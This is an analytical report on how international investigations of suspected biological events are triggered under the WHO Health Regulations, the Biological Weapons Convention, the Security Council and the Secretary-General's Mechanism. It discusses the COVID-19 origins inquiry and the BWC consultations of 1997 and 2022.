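# Triggering rules for international investigations of biological events

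## What a triggering rule is and which bodies have one

A triggering rule sets when an international investigation starts and who starts it. For biological events, there are four routes to an investigation: the World Health Organization (WHO), the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the United Nations Security Council and the UN Secretary-General. Each covers a different kind of event. But a disease outbreak can result from natural causes, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release, and the cause may be unknown in the early days. A government that wants an investigation to help find the cause may therefore have to choose a route before it knows which one applies.

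Bacteria, viruses and toxins occur in nature, so finding one at the site of an outbreak does not show that anybody put it there, as Jakob, Kloth and Mergler (2024) point out in *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons*. Signs of genetic engineering do not prove a deliberate release either, because a modified pathogen may have escaped from a laboratory doing ordinary medical research. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* (Brackmann, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2025) lists several clues that an outbreak is deliberate: first cases that appear far apart but carry nearly identical strains, unusually high lethality, odd symptoms, and an agent that is unusual for the region or the season. Gathering such clues takes time, and people often suspect an attack before that work is done. When Legionnaires' disease broke out in 2023 in a Polish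 city that served as a hub for aid to Ukraine, there was talk of a deliberate release, as there had been during an Ebola outbreak in Uganda the year before. Local health agencies found natural causes in both cases. An attack may also look like a natural or accidental outbreak, as the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies noted in *Investigating Outbreaks* (2020).

The existing routes are poorly suited to an outbreak of unknown origin, meaning one that could still be natural, accidental or deliberate. The *Joint Assessment Mechanism White Paper* (2021), from the Washington nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), places such events at the "seam" between WHO, which is well placed to assess natural outbreaks, and the Secretary-General, who can investigate deliberate use. An accidental leak from a civilian laboratory doing peaceful work is not weapons use and does not by itself breach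 the BWC, so security bodies may have no grounds to investigate it, leaving only the health route.

### The four routes

The main legal instrument for outbreaks at WHO, the UN's specialised agency for health, is the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding rules on reporting and verifying health events that may spread across borders. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, they bind 196 countries, and the latest text, current since September 2025, applies to 182 of those. Whether the IHR cover an event does not depend on its cause. The text that WHO circulated with its *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) defines disease as a harmful illness or medical condition "irrespective of origin or source", which includes illness from an anthrax attack as well as seasonal influenza. The purpose of the IHR is a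 public health response, so whether somebody broke a disarmament treaty is a question for other bodies.

The BWC is the 1972 treaty banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has 189 states parties, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) in *Biological Weapons Convention*. The relevant event is a breach of the treaty, which can happen without anybody falling ill, for example if a state hides a stockpile. The BWC has no inspectorate. Article V commits members to consult one another about problems, and Article VI lets a member ask the Security Council to investigate an alleged breach. Talks on a verification system began in 1994 and collapsed in 2001. Compliance and verification are now back on the agenda of a working group, which had five negotiating days left to finish its report after its August 2026 session, according to NTI in *Biological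 Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

The Security Council is the UN organ with primary responsibility for international peace and security. Article 34 of the UN Charter gives it the power to investigate disputes, and Chapter VII gives it powers of enforcement, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* by the research organisation Security Council Report. A biological event can come before the Council as a BWC complaint or as a threat to peace. Such a threat need not involve a weapon. In 2014 the Council determined that the natural Ebola outbreak in West Africa threatened international peace and security, as Jakob and colleagues recount.

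The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the United Nations' *Voting System* page, a substantive decision needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member. A negative vote from any of the five is a veto, which defeats the proposal even if the other fourteen members support it. A permanent member that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain, and the proposal still passes if it has nine votes. The threshold stays at nine however many members abstain, so seven abstentions defeat a proposal without a veto.

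Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but the veto does not apply to them, so states have a reason to argue about whether a decision is procedural. Such disagreements marked the UN's early years, and in 1949 the General Assembly recommended a list of matters for the Council to treat as procedural, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods*. The Charter also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from voting on decisions under Chapter VI, which covers peaceful settlement and includes Article 34.

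The fourth route is the Secretary-General's Mechanism, which gives the UN Secretary-General standing authority to investigate reports of chemical or biological weapons use. The General Assembly established it in 1987 and the Security Council reaffirmed it in 1988, according to UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. A group of experts wrote its Guidelines and Procedures, which appear in the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* (1989), and the Assembly endorsed them a year later. The mechanism has no permanent team. Instead, the Secretary-General calls on experts and laboratories that member states have nominated. It covers only weapons use, so a report of a secret weapons laboratory falls outside it. Most chemical cases now go to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the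 inspectorate of the Chemical Weapons Convention. UNODA has therefore concentrated on preparing the mechanism for biological events, although no Secretary-General has yet used it for one.

### Six parts of a triggering rule

These routes developed separately, in different decades and for different purposes, and their texts use different terms. Breaking each rule into the same six parts makes the rules easier to compare.

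- The triggering event is the kind of occurrence the rule covers. For the Secretary-General's Mechanism, it is the possible use of a weapon.
- Standing is the right to ask for an investigation. Any UN member state may report alleged weapons use to the Secretary-General, including a state that has no part in the conflict.
- The decision-maker is the person or body that determines whether to go ahead. For a complaint under Article VI of the BWC, this is the Security Council.
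- The evidence threshold is how much information a request must contain before an investigation may begin. UNODA's *Types of information to be provided as available by a Member State* asks a state that reports weapons use to describe, as far as possible, what made it suspicious, such as an outbreak of a disease not native to the area, and when and where it happened.
- The deadline is the time allowed for a step. Under the IHR, a state must answer or at least acknowledge a request from WHO for verification within 24 hours.
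- Access covers the terms on which investigators may enter the host state, the state on whose territory they would work. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention accept in advance, under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, that inspectors may come.

Some triggering rules lack a part, such as a standing requirement or a deadline. The IHR text that WHO circulated allows it to take up reports from sources other than states, so WHO does not need a state's request and the question of standing hardly arises. The BWC gives members standing to complain to the Security Council but sets no deadline for the Council to deal with the complaint.

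Similar wording can also describe different duties. Under the IHR, a government has 24 hours to reply to WHO. Under the United Nations' Guidelines and Procedures, the Secretary-General should decide within 24 hours, "if possible", whether to send a team. The target for dispatching it is a further 48 hours, with the same qualification. Neither 24-hour period is a measure of how soon investigators arrive.

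To meet the evidence threshold, a request has to show that there is something worth investigating. It does not have to prove that an attack took place, since that is what the investigation is for. The United Nations Guidelines and Procedures call for assessing how sufficient, conclusive and credible a report's information is, but they set no minimum for any of the three. The Secretary-General may also ask the reporting state for clarification if the information is thin or ambiguous. In practice, the threshold therefore depends a good deal on who is assessing the report.

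### Starting an inquiry, entering a territory, assigning blame

Starting an inquiry, entering a territory and assigning blame are separate acts, and a body may have the authority for one but not the others. Discussions of these powers often conflate the three.

An investigation can begin without ever reaching the site. In 1981 and 1982, before the present mechanism existed, the Secretary-General opened investigations into American allegations of chemical and toxin weapons use in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. According to Jakob and colleagues, none of the accused governments would cooperate, so the experts could not work on site, and they reached no definite conclusion. The United Nations' Guidelines and Procedures, written in 1989, treat separately the questions of when an on-site investigation should become an "obligatory consequence" and how to obtain the strongest commitment from states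 to receive one. They make recommendations on both and leave acceptance to the Secretary-General and the states affected.

Entry usually depends on host consent, the host state's agreement to let investigators in, which it can give case by case or in advance by treaty. Under WHO's International Health Regulations (IHR), "verification" means that a state provides information confirming the status of an event on its territory, which it can do without admitting foreign experts. The term can confuse readers used to arms control, who might expect it to involve inspectors.

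Assigning blame is a further step. Investigators may establish that a pathogen was present, then that somebody released it on purpose, and then, if the evidence allows, who did it. The Secretary-General has a general mandate to ascertain the facts. Jakob and colleagues read this mandate as leaving room for attribution, but whether a particular mission tries to trace an attack to a laboratory or a perpetrator would depend on the request, the circumstances and the politics of the case. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors only determine facts, and the Executive Council, a committee of member states, then considers whether any breach occurred. A vote to start such an inspection is not a finding that the inspected state has done anything wrong.

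### From automatic to discretionary

Triggering rules also differ in how much choice they leave to the decision-maker. Under an automatic trigger, at one end of the scale, defined facts start an investigation without a new political decision. Under full discretion, at the other end, the decision-maker may refuse a request for any reason and need not give one. Two voting rules fall in between. Under "launch unless blocked", a requested investigation goes ahead unless a set majority votes to stop it. Under "launch only if approved", it goes ahead only if a set majority votes for it.

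The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspection is a clear case of launch unless blocked. When a member requests one, which is a short-notice inspection of another member, preparations begin once the request meets the formal requirements. The Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection. It can do so only by a three-quarter majority of all its members, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The requesting and inspected states take no part in that decision. The Security Council works by launch only if approved, because a proposal to investigate a BWC complaint needs nine votes and no veto.

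The choice of default can matter more than the balance of opinion. Suppose a body of fifteen states receives a request for an investigation, and five states support it, four oppose it and six abstain. If the request needs nine votes in favour, it fails by four, even if no state has a veto. If the investigation goes ahead unless three quarters of all members vote to stop it, opponents need twelve votes and have only four, so it proceeds. The outcomes differ because abstaining has the same effect as opposing the request under the first rule and supporting it under the second.

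Routes that do not depend on a vote are harder to classify as discretionary or automatic. The Secretary-General alone decides whether to launch an investigation, but the United Nations' Guidelines and Procedures recommend an on-site inquiry whenever the information warrants one, with refusal expected only in "extraordinary circumstances". This puts the office somewhere in the middle, with a presumption in favour of investigating. WHO is closer to the automatic end when it requests information. Under the IHR, it "shall" seek verification of outside reports about events that may constitute an international health emergency, though this duty starts only an exchange of information.

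Even an automatic trigger requires some judgement. If a rule required an investigation after any outbreak of a disease foreign to the region, somebody would still have to establish that the disease was foreign and that the cases were real. Once those facts were established, nobody could decline to investigate. The trigger also governs only the start of the investigation, so the team might still have to wait for visas to enter the country.

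## The World Health Organization's power to ask for verification

WHO can start asking about an outbreak based on a news report or a message from a doctor. This makes the WHO route the easiest of the four to trigger, but WHO can demand only information. Articles 9, 10 and 12 of the IHR cover the steps from the first unofficial report to a declared international emergency, and none of them gives WHO a right of entry.

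### From an unofficial report to a request

Normally, the first report comes from the affected state. Under Article 6 of the IHR, in the text that WHO circulated in 2024, a government must assess health events on its territory and notify WHO of any that may constitute a "public health emergency of international concern". This is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may call for a coordinated response. The government must notify WHO within 24 hours of its assessment, but Article 6 sets no deadline for the assessment. Annex 1 requires each state to develop the capacity to assess urgent events within 48 hours, but a slow or reluctant ministry that takes longer also delays the start of the 24 hours.

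Article 9 covers events that the state has not reported. WHO "may" consider reports from other sources but does not have to. If it does, it must assess them by established epidemiological principles and tell the state what it has learned. Before acting on a report, it must also consult the state and try to obtain verification. WHO may keep its source confidential only where it has good reason to, a limit that matters to a doctor or laboratory worker who has spoken out against the government's wishes.

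Other governments can also alert WHO. If infected travellers, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods crossing a border give a state evidence of a health risk abroad, it must inform WHO within 24 hours, "as far as practicable". Under the BWC, by contrast, a state that suspects its neighbour can choose whether to complain.

When the reported event may be an international emergency, Article 10 obliges WHO to ask the state for verification. Within 24 hours, the state must reply or acknowledge the request and send whatever public health information it has available. If its health officials have only just begun to look into the cases, a short message saying so may be enough to meet these obligations.

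WHO must also offer to help the state assess how likely the disease is to spread internationally, whether it could interfere with international traffic and whether the control measures are adequate. The offer can include international support for on-site assessments, but the national authorities would conduct and coordinate them. The matters to be assessed do not include how the outbreak began. Article 6 does require a state that has notified WHO of an event to keep sending details, including, where possible, the "source and type of the risk", but the state only has to pass on what it knows.

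The table shows which steps are compulsory under the text in force since September 2025.

| Step | Who acts | Compulsory? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take up an unofficial report (Article 9) | WHO | No | None |
| Ask the state to verify a possible international emergency (Article 10) | WHO | Yes | None |
| Reply or acknowledge, and send available information (Article 10) | Host state | Yes | 24 hours |
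| Offer to collaborate (Article 10) | WHO | Yes | None |
| Accept the offer (Article 10) | Host state | No | None |
| Share information with other states after a refusal (Article 10) | WHO | Recommended | None |
| Determine whether the event is an international emergency (Article 12) | Director-General | Yes | 48 hours to reach agreement with the state |
| Admit an international team | Host state | No | None |

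### When the state refuses

A state may refuse WHO's offer or leave it unanswered, without giving a reason. WHO should then share what it knows about the event with other states if the size of the public health risk justifies this. It should also consider the state's views and keep encouraging it to accept. The pressure on the state comes from what other governments may do with the information, such as restricting travel. A government that expects those restrictions whatever it does has little reason to accept the offer.

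Article 11 generally requires WHO to keep information from official notifications and consultations to itself until certain conditions are met, such as the Director-General declaring an international emergency, WHO confirming international spread, or the state lacking the capacity to contain the disease. This gives governments some assurance that an early report will not immediately reach everyone else. The restriction does not cover reports from unofficial sources, but WHO must still consult the state before sharing them.

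Under Article 12, WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare an international emergency, and the host state has no veto. The Director-General must consult the state first. If the two do not agree within 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee of experts selected by the Director-General. The state can present its case to the committee but cannot postpone the meeting to do so. The Director-General must then weigh the committee's advice along with the state's information, the scientific evidence and the risk of international spread.

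A declaration leads to temporary recommendations, which the IHR define as non-binding advice. It also allows WHO to offer further help, including support for on-site assessments, which the state may again decline. A government can therefore keep investigators out even after WHO declares an emergency over its objections.

### The COVID-19 inquiry

WHO's inquiry into the origin of COVID-19 began with a request from the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, rather than under Article 10. The request came on 19 May 2020, after the Director-General had declared an international emergency on 30 January. In one paragraph of *COVID-19 response* (2020), better known as resolution WHA73.1, the Assembly asked the Director-General to help identify the "zoonotic source" of the virus, meaning the animals it came from, and its route into the human population. He was to work with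 countries and with the international organisations for animal health and for food and agriculture. The Assembly suggested "scientific and collaborative field missions" as one way to do this.

More than 130 countries co-sponsored the resolution and the Assembly adopted it by consensus, according to *Historic health assembly ends with global commitment to COVID-19 response* (2020), published by PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. The text took weeks to negotiate and was not binding, the development news service Devex reported in *Governments strike a deal on COVID-19 review, equal treatment access*. The paragraph on the virus's origin did not name a country to visit, set a date or require anyone to receive a mission. It mentioned only an animal source, and WHO and China had to agree afterwards on whether investigators could consider a laboratory accident.

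WHO (2020) set out the agreed terms of reference in a final draft dated 31 July. The work would begin with short-term studies in Wuhan, where doctors first detected the disease. Longer-term studies would follow, possibly elsewhere in China, in neighbouring countries or further afield. The terms excluded no hypothesis. They required China and WHO to agree on the final composition of the international team, and they put the team's visit "at an appropriate time". They also allowed for some of the short-term studies to be partly complete before the team started, in which case it would build on that work. China therefore had a say in who came and when, and its own scientists might have done some of the research before the team arrived.

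The joint mission ran from 14 January to 10 February 2021, nearly eight months after the resolution and almost a year after the Director-General declared the emergency. According to the joint report from WHO (2021), 17 Chinese and 17 international experts took part. They reviewed the progress of the short-term studies, visited sites, interviewed people, and obtained further data and analyses on request. The resolution's narrow wording did not confine them, as they also assessed four ways the virus might have reached humans, including a laboratory incident.

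In July 2021 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, proposed a second phase of the investigation into Covid's origins. It included audits of laboratories and research institutions in the area of the first known human cases, according to Inquirer's *China says WHO plan to audit labs in Covid origins probe 'arrogant'* (2021). China's foreign ministry said that Chinese experts were considering the proposal and that any further research required consensus, according to South China Morning Post's *China reviewing WHO proposal for new study into coronavirus origins*. A consensus rule would have let China block any plan it opposed.

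On 22 July Zeng Yixin, vice minister of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan. Moritsugu (2021) reported in *China won't accept WHO's second phase plan to study COVID-19 origins* that Zeng objected to further investigation of a possible laboratory leak, which the first mission had already considered, and wanted the search extended to other countries. He said China supported scientific work on the origin but opposed "politicizing" it. Tedros had said the week before that there had been a "premature push" to rule out a leak after the first phase. The two sides therefore disagreed partly about whether the first mission had done enough to end investigation of a leak, and no rule gave either side the authority to decide.

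China's refusal did not violate Articles 9, 10 or 12. The Assembly's resolution was not binding, and the terms of reference had outlined a second phase without committing China to any particular plan. It is less clear whether China had to provide the raw data from the early days of the pandemic that Tedros also requested. Article 6 requires a state to keep sending WHO "sufficiently detailed" information about an event it has notified. WHO could argue that this includes early case records, and a state could reply that summaries are detailed enough. Even if WHO were right, it would have no power to collect the records itself.

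After the refusal, WHO again asked for the early data and invited nominations for a new scientific advisory group, SAGO, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO calls on China to co-operate*. SAGO would advise on how to study the emergence of new pathogens, and WHO published a general framework for such studies in 2024. The group's first task was to support the studies the joint mission had recommended, but as an advisory body it could not make China host them.

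### The Independent Panel's call for access

Resolution WHA73.1 had also asked for an impartial evaluation of the international response to COVID-19. This evaluation did not depend on one host state's consent in the same way, because it mainly examined WHO's own performance and how the IHR worked. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response carried it out and reported in May 2021. According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, the panel found that the IHR "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action".

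The Panel wanted WHO to have two new powers, which it summarised in *Expert independent panel calls for urgent reform of pandemic prevention*. WHO could publish information about outbreaks with pandemic potential immediately, without seeking approval, and it could send experts to investigate "at the shortest possible notice". WHO, rather than the host state, would have decided on access. The trigger would not have been automatic, because WHO would not have been obliged to send a team. Whether WHO investigated would have depended on which outbreaks counted as having pandemic potential, a definition that the Panel thought needed refining, and on whether a Director-General was willing to use the power against a member state. The Panel recommended a single seven-year term for Directors-General to protect their independence, as PBS's *International panel calls for overhaul of pandemic preparedness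 efforts* reported.

Associated Press' *Panel suggests WHO should have more power to stop pandemics* (2021) described "guaranteed rights of access" as a contentious idea because member states would have to give up some of their own powers. PBS doubted that countries would agree. A government might welcome foreign experts during an outbreak it cannot control and still object to a standing right of entry, because it could not know in advance what the experts would examine or how its rivals would use the findings. China raised similar objections to the laboratory audits two months later. The Panel's proposal would have removed the delay that held up the COVID-19 mission, but only by taking away states' choice over whether to admit investigators, which they most wanted to keep.

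### The American amendments of 2022

In January 2022 the United States proposed a package of IHR amendments with weaker demands on access and stronger demands on timing. The full text appears in WHO's *Proposal for amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2022). The table compares the proposal's main points on verification and access with the earlier rules and those that states eventually adopted.

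| Point | Before | American proposal | In force since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State's assessment of an event | 48-hour standard for urgent events in Annex 1, no deadline in Article 6 | 48-hour deadline in Article 6 | 48-hour standard for urgent events in Annex 1, no deadline in Article 6 |
| WHO's request for verification | No deadline | 24 hours | No deadline |
| State does not answer WHO's offer | No set period | Counts as rejection after 48 hours | No set period |
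| WHO's sharing of information after a refusal | "May" share | Must share immediately | "Should" share |
| Access to sites in a declared emergency | No duty | Reasonable efforts, or reasons for refusal | No duty |
| Oversight by states | No dedicated committee | Compliance Committee | Committee to support implementation |

The biggest practical change would have been that a state could no longer delay matters by leaving WHO's offer unanswered. After 48 hours, WHO could have treated the offer as rejected and informed other governments. A state that turned down WHO's help with its response would also have had to explain why, and WHO would have passed the explanation on.

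The provision on site visits was much weaker than the Panel's. It would have applied only after the Director-General had determined that there was an international emergency, which may be too late to gather some kinds of evidence. The state would have had to make "reasonable efforts" to allow short-term access, in compliance with its own law, but could have refused if it gave its reasons. The Compliance Committee, with six government experts from each WHO region, would also have needed a state's consent to gather information on its territory. Under another clause, WHO would have developed early warning criteria to help it assess the risk from events "of unknown causes or sources", but it would have gained no new power to investigate the cause.

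The American text thus left host consent in place, though some critics still saw it as an imposition. *The Road to IHR Reform*, by Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows developing countries' interests, described the proposals as pushing "onerous IHR obligations on developing countries". The complaint is partly fair about the deadlines, because a country with few laboratories would struggle to assess an unfamiliar outbreak within 48 hours and might then face criticism for lacking capacity. It is less fair about the duty to explain a refusal, which requires no laboratory.

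### What changed in 2024

At the May 2022 Assembly, governments could agree only on technical changes, chiefly to shorten the time before future amendments took effect, from 24 months to 12. They then considered more than 300 proposals and adopted a much smaller package by consensus on 1 June 2024. It took effect on 19 September 2025.

The main change to verification replaced "may" with "should" in the rule on sharing information after a refusal. WHO is now expected to share the information when the risk is serious enough, but it can still decide not to. Article 9 and the 24-hour limits in Article 10 stayed the same. None of the American provisions on site access were adopted.

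The amendments also created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely between states, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious disruption. *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (2024), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, notes that the label imposes no additional requirements on states under the IHR. It also describes the new implementation committee as facilitative and notes that the amendments set up no compulsory procedure for enforcing compliance.

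Eleven states rejected even this package: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven said they first needed approval from their parliaments and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have acted for political reasons, mostly a belief that the IHR interfere with national sovereignty. The changes to verification offer little support for this view, since the move from "may" to "should" concerns what WHO does and takes no decision away from the host state.

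Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had a later timetable because they had rejected the 2022 changes. WHO gave them until 19 March 2026 to reject the new amendments, which would otherwise apply to them from 19 September 2026. A state that rejects the amendments remains bound by the earlier text, so it must still answer WHO within 24 hours.

The United States endorsed the package in June 2024 under President Biden but rejected it in 2025 under President Trump. It also gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave WHO, and the one-year notice period ended in January 2026. Argentina announced its own departure in 2025. A state can take part in the IHR without being a WHO member, as Palestine has since December 2025. A state that left WHO but remained in the IHR would still have to reply to requests for verification, but it could not vote in the Assembly if members proposed another inquiry like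 the one into COVID-19.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The Independent Panel had also called for a new convention on pandemics. Member states adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, with a clause that addresses the sovereignty objection. Under Article 22, nothing in the agreement gives WHO's Secretariat or its Director-General authority to direct or prescribe a state's laws or policies, or to "impose any requirements that Parties take specific actions", such as travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns (WHO, 2025). Admitting investigators is not among the examples, but it is a specific action, so WHO could hardly use the agreement to claim a right of entry. The clause concerns only the new agreement, so it does not reduce WHO's existing powers under the IHR.

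Enforcement is equally limited. The agreement provides for a mechanism to help states carry it out, but this mechanism must be "non-adversarial" and "non-punitive" and can make only non-binding recommendations. Disputes go to arbitration only if the states involved agree in writing.

States cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens, their genetic data, and the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. Negotiators were due to submit the annex to the Assembly in 2026. The target is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). If the annex works as intended, scientists abroad could study a new pathogen's genome soon after it appears. They would still need the host state's permission to visit the hospitals, markets or laboratories where they might learn how the outbreak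 began.

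## Complaints under the Biological Weapons Convention and the Security Council's vote

A government that suspects another of making or keeping biological weapons, rather than of hiding an outbreak, can call a meeting of the BWC's members under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. States have called two formal meetings under Article V and lodged one complaint under Article VI, none of which led to an investigation.

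### Article V and the right to a meeting

The duty to consult under Article V covers "any problems" with the treaty's objective or application, so a state can invoke it without alleging a breach. The consultations can be just talks between two governments. The United States held such talks with the Soviet Union about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, with limited success, according to *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

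The treaty does not explain how to call a wider meeting. Members worked out a procedure later at their review conferences, held about every five years. In 1986 they recognised every member's right to request a consultative meeting. In 1991 they added time limits, which appear in the Third BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (1992). A state sends its request to Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the depositaries that look after the treaty. They must inform all members immediately and hold an informal meeting within 30 days to discuss arrangements for the formal one, which must follow within 60 days of the request.

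Under this procedure, the depositaries cannot refuse a request, and the requesting state does not have to submit evidence. One state can therefore automatically trigger a formal meeting, even if every other member objects, but this starts only a discussion. The meeting may suggest ways to clarify a problem, with help from technical experts, and may start "appropriate international procedures" within the UN. It has no inspectors and no right to visit a laboratory. In 1991 members also promised a "specific, timely response" to any allegation of a breach, but the accused state decides what its response contains.

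In 1991, Chile, Panama, Peru and Venezuela proposed that any member could ask the UN Secretary-General for a fact-finding inquiry into any concern about compliance, and that members would have to cooperate with it. The conference did not adopt the proposal. Members promised full cooperation only with the Secretary-General's investigations of alleged weapons use, so a suspected secret stockpile remained a matter for consultations or the Security Council.

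The accusing and accused states both take part in an Article V meeting and its decisions. The 1991 procedure uses rule 28 of the review conferences' *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, which requires delegates to make every effort to reach consensus on matters of substance. If they fail and a delegate wants a vote, the president postpones it for 48 hours so that negotiations can continue. A two-thirds majority of those voting can then decide, if it includes more than half of the participating states.

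Formal meetings decide by consensus in practice, though the rules allow a vote as a last resort. If 89 states attended and all voted, 60 could adopt a conclusion over the objections of the accused. Neither formal meeting has tried this. A vote would show how many governments believed the accusation, but it would not give them any new facts.

### Cuba and the United States, 1997

Cuba called the first formal meeting, accusing the United States of releasing *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, over Cuban territory. The United States called the allegation "outrageous". Cuba sent its request to Russia as one of the depositaries, and Russia arranged an informal meeting at which members settled the dates and procedures for the formal meeting.

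The British ambassador Ian Soutar chaired the formal meeting from 25 to 27 August 1997. According to UNIDIR, Cuba and the United States each had 30 minutes to present their case, and both then made further statements before other governments spoke. Some members thought this was enough to satisfy Article V, while others wanted more time to examine the evidence. The United Nations' *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) is two pages long.

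Members had until 27 September to submit written observations, which could include the views of their technical experts, and thirteen did so. Several found that the evidence did not support the allegation or that there was no causal link between the alleged release and the infestation. Others remained unconvinced or could not reach a view in the time available. Cuba and the United States could then comment on these observations in writing.

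Soutar and six vice-chairs from different regions then drafted a final report. They cited the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time, and wrote that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion". The process took about six months. Cuba did not take the matter further or ask for specialised assistance, which UNIDIR suggests it could have sought from the World Meteorological Organization or the Food and Agriculture Organization.

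UNIDIR reasonably considers the 1997 consultation a procedural success because both governments were heard and the written round helped. But an insect pest can be released deliberately, arrive on imported plants or spread from a neighbouring island, and field data are needed to tell which happened. The thirteen governments were judging material that the two parties had selected, and nobody was responsible for collecting more.

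### Russia, Ukraine and the United States, 2022

The second meeting concerned biological laboratories in Ukraine. Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations* describes how Russia had campaigned for years about what it called "biolabs" and stepped up its claims in 2022. On 6 March, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia said its forces had found evidence of American-funded military biological programmes there. Ukraine and the United States denied this. UNODA repeatedly said that the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

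Russia sent both governments lists of questions in June, and on 29 June it requested a formal consultative meeting, which UNODA noted was the second in the treaty's history. The United States replied in August that the Russian document contained assertions and mischaracterisations instead of factual questions.

States can meet a deadline for a meeting without starting its substantive work, as they did here. According to UNODA (2022), the informal meeting took place on 27 July, 28 days after the request. The formal meeting opened on 26 August, day 58, with a brief procedural session without interpreters. It resumed on 5 September, day 68, when Russia presented its case.

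The meeting was private. Governments agreed not to broadcast it or keep summary records, although they could publish their own statements as working papers. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) lists 89 participating members, plus Syria, which had signed the treaty but not ratified it. Ukraine and the United States replied to Russia on 5 and 6 September. On 7 September, 42 member delegations made statements, and the three governments could respond again.

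A small number of governments supported Russia, a larger and mostly Western group dismissed its claims as disinformation, and a third group, mainly from the global South, took more cautious positions. In a report adopted by consensus, the participants agreed that the consultation had followed the 1991 procedure and welcomed the efforts of the three governments involved to clarify their positions. On the substance, they recorded that "no consensus was reached regarding the outcome".

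Because the meeting reached no conclusion, each side could describe it as it wished. The United States later said that it and Ukraine had refuted every allegation. Russia, China and six other states said in a joint statement that the answers were insufficient. A conclusion from technical experts might not have changed Russia's position, but it would have given undecided governments more to rely on than the parties' own accounts.

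### Article VI and the Council's own powers

Under Article VI, any BWC member that "finds" another member in breach may lodge a complaint with the Security Council. This wording is more demanding than Article V's, since the complaining state must already have concluded that there is a breach. The complaint "should include all possible evidence confirming its validity". Every member undertakes to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts in response.

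The treaty cannot require the Security Council to act on a complaint, because the Council takes its powers from the UN Charter. The Third BWC Review Conference therefore only "invites" the Council to consider a complaint immediately, take whatever investigative measures it thinks necessary and inform members of the results.

The Security Council can also investigate without a BWC complaint. Under Article 34 of the UN Charter, it may investigate any dispute, or any situation that might cause international friction or lead to a dispute, to determine whether its continuation is likely to endanger international peace and security. The Council does not first have to find that a threat to peace exists. In principle, it could use Article 34 to investigate an unexplained outbreak that was causing tension between neighbouring countries, even if nobody had alleged a treaty breach.

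The table compares the three procedures.

| | BWC Article V | BWC Article VI | Charter Article 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Any problem with the treaty's aims or application | A breach of the treaty | A dispute, or a situation that might lead to one |
| Standing | Any BWC member | Any BWC member | No request necessary |
| Decision-maker | None: depositaries must call the meeting | Security Council | Security Council |
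| Evidence threshold | None | "All possible evidence" | None in the text |
| Deadline | 30 days for the informal meeting, 60 for the formal one | None | None |
| Duty to cooperate | With the meeting | With an investigation by the Council | None specific to Article 34 |

Article VI adds little to the Council's power to start an inquiry. It mainly adds a duty to cooperate, which BWC members accept in advance. The article does not specify what cooperation involves, such as how soon a state must admit a team or which buildings it must open. Whether the Council could impose access under Chapter VII is a separate matter.

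A complaint must pass two votes. Placing it on the Council's agenda is a procedural decision, so no permanent member can veto the debate, but deciding to investigate is a substantive decision, which any permanent member can veto. During the BWC negotiations, one suggestion was that the permanent members give up the veto for decisions to investigate alleged breaches, but the treaty did not include it.

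### The complaint of October 2022

Russia became the first state to use Article VI on 24 October 2022, almost half a century after the treaty took effect in 1975. In a letter to the Council's president, it argued that Ukraine and the United States had not given the explanations needed to remove its concerns, and it attached a draft resolution to set up an investigation.

The draft proposed a commission of all fifteen Council members. It would have reported to the Council with recommendations by 30 November and then informed the BWC's Ninth Review Conference, which was due to open on 28 November. The Secretary-General and the BWC's small support unit in Geneva would have assisted the commission. The draft did not specify who would chair the commission or how it would gather evidence and reach its findings.

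The commission would have consisted of the same fifteen Security Council members that voted on whether to create it, including Russia and the United States. In *Explanation of vote by First Deputy Permanent Representative Dmitry Polyanskiy*, Russia's deputy ambassador presented this as an advantage because it would stop Western countries from deciding matters on their own. But it also meant that diplomats who had argued about the allegations since March would be investigating them. Such an inquiry needs microbiologists and people who can inspect laboratory records, and the draft did not provide for appointing any.

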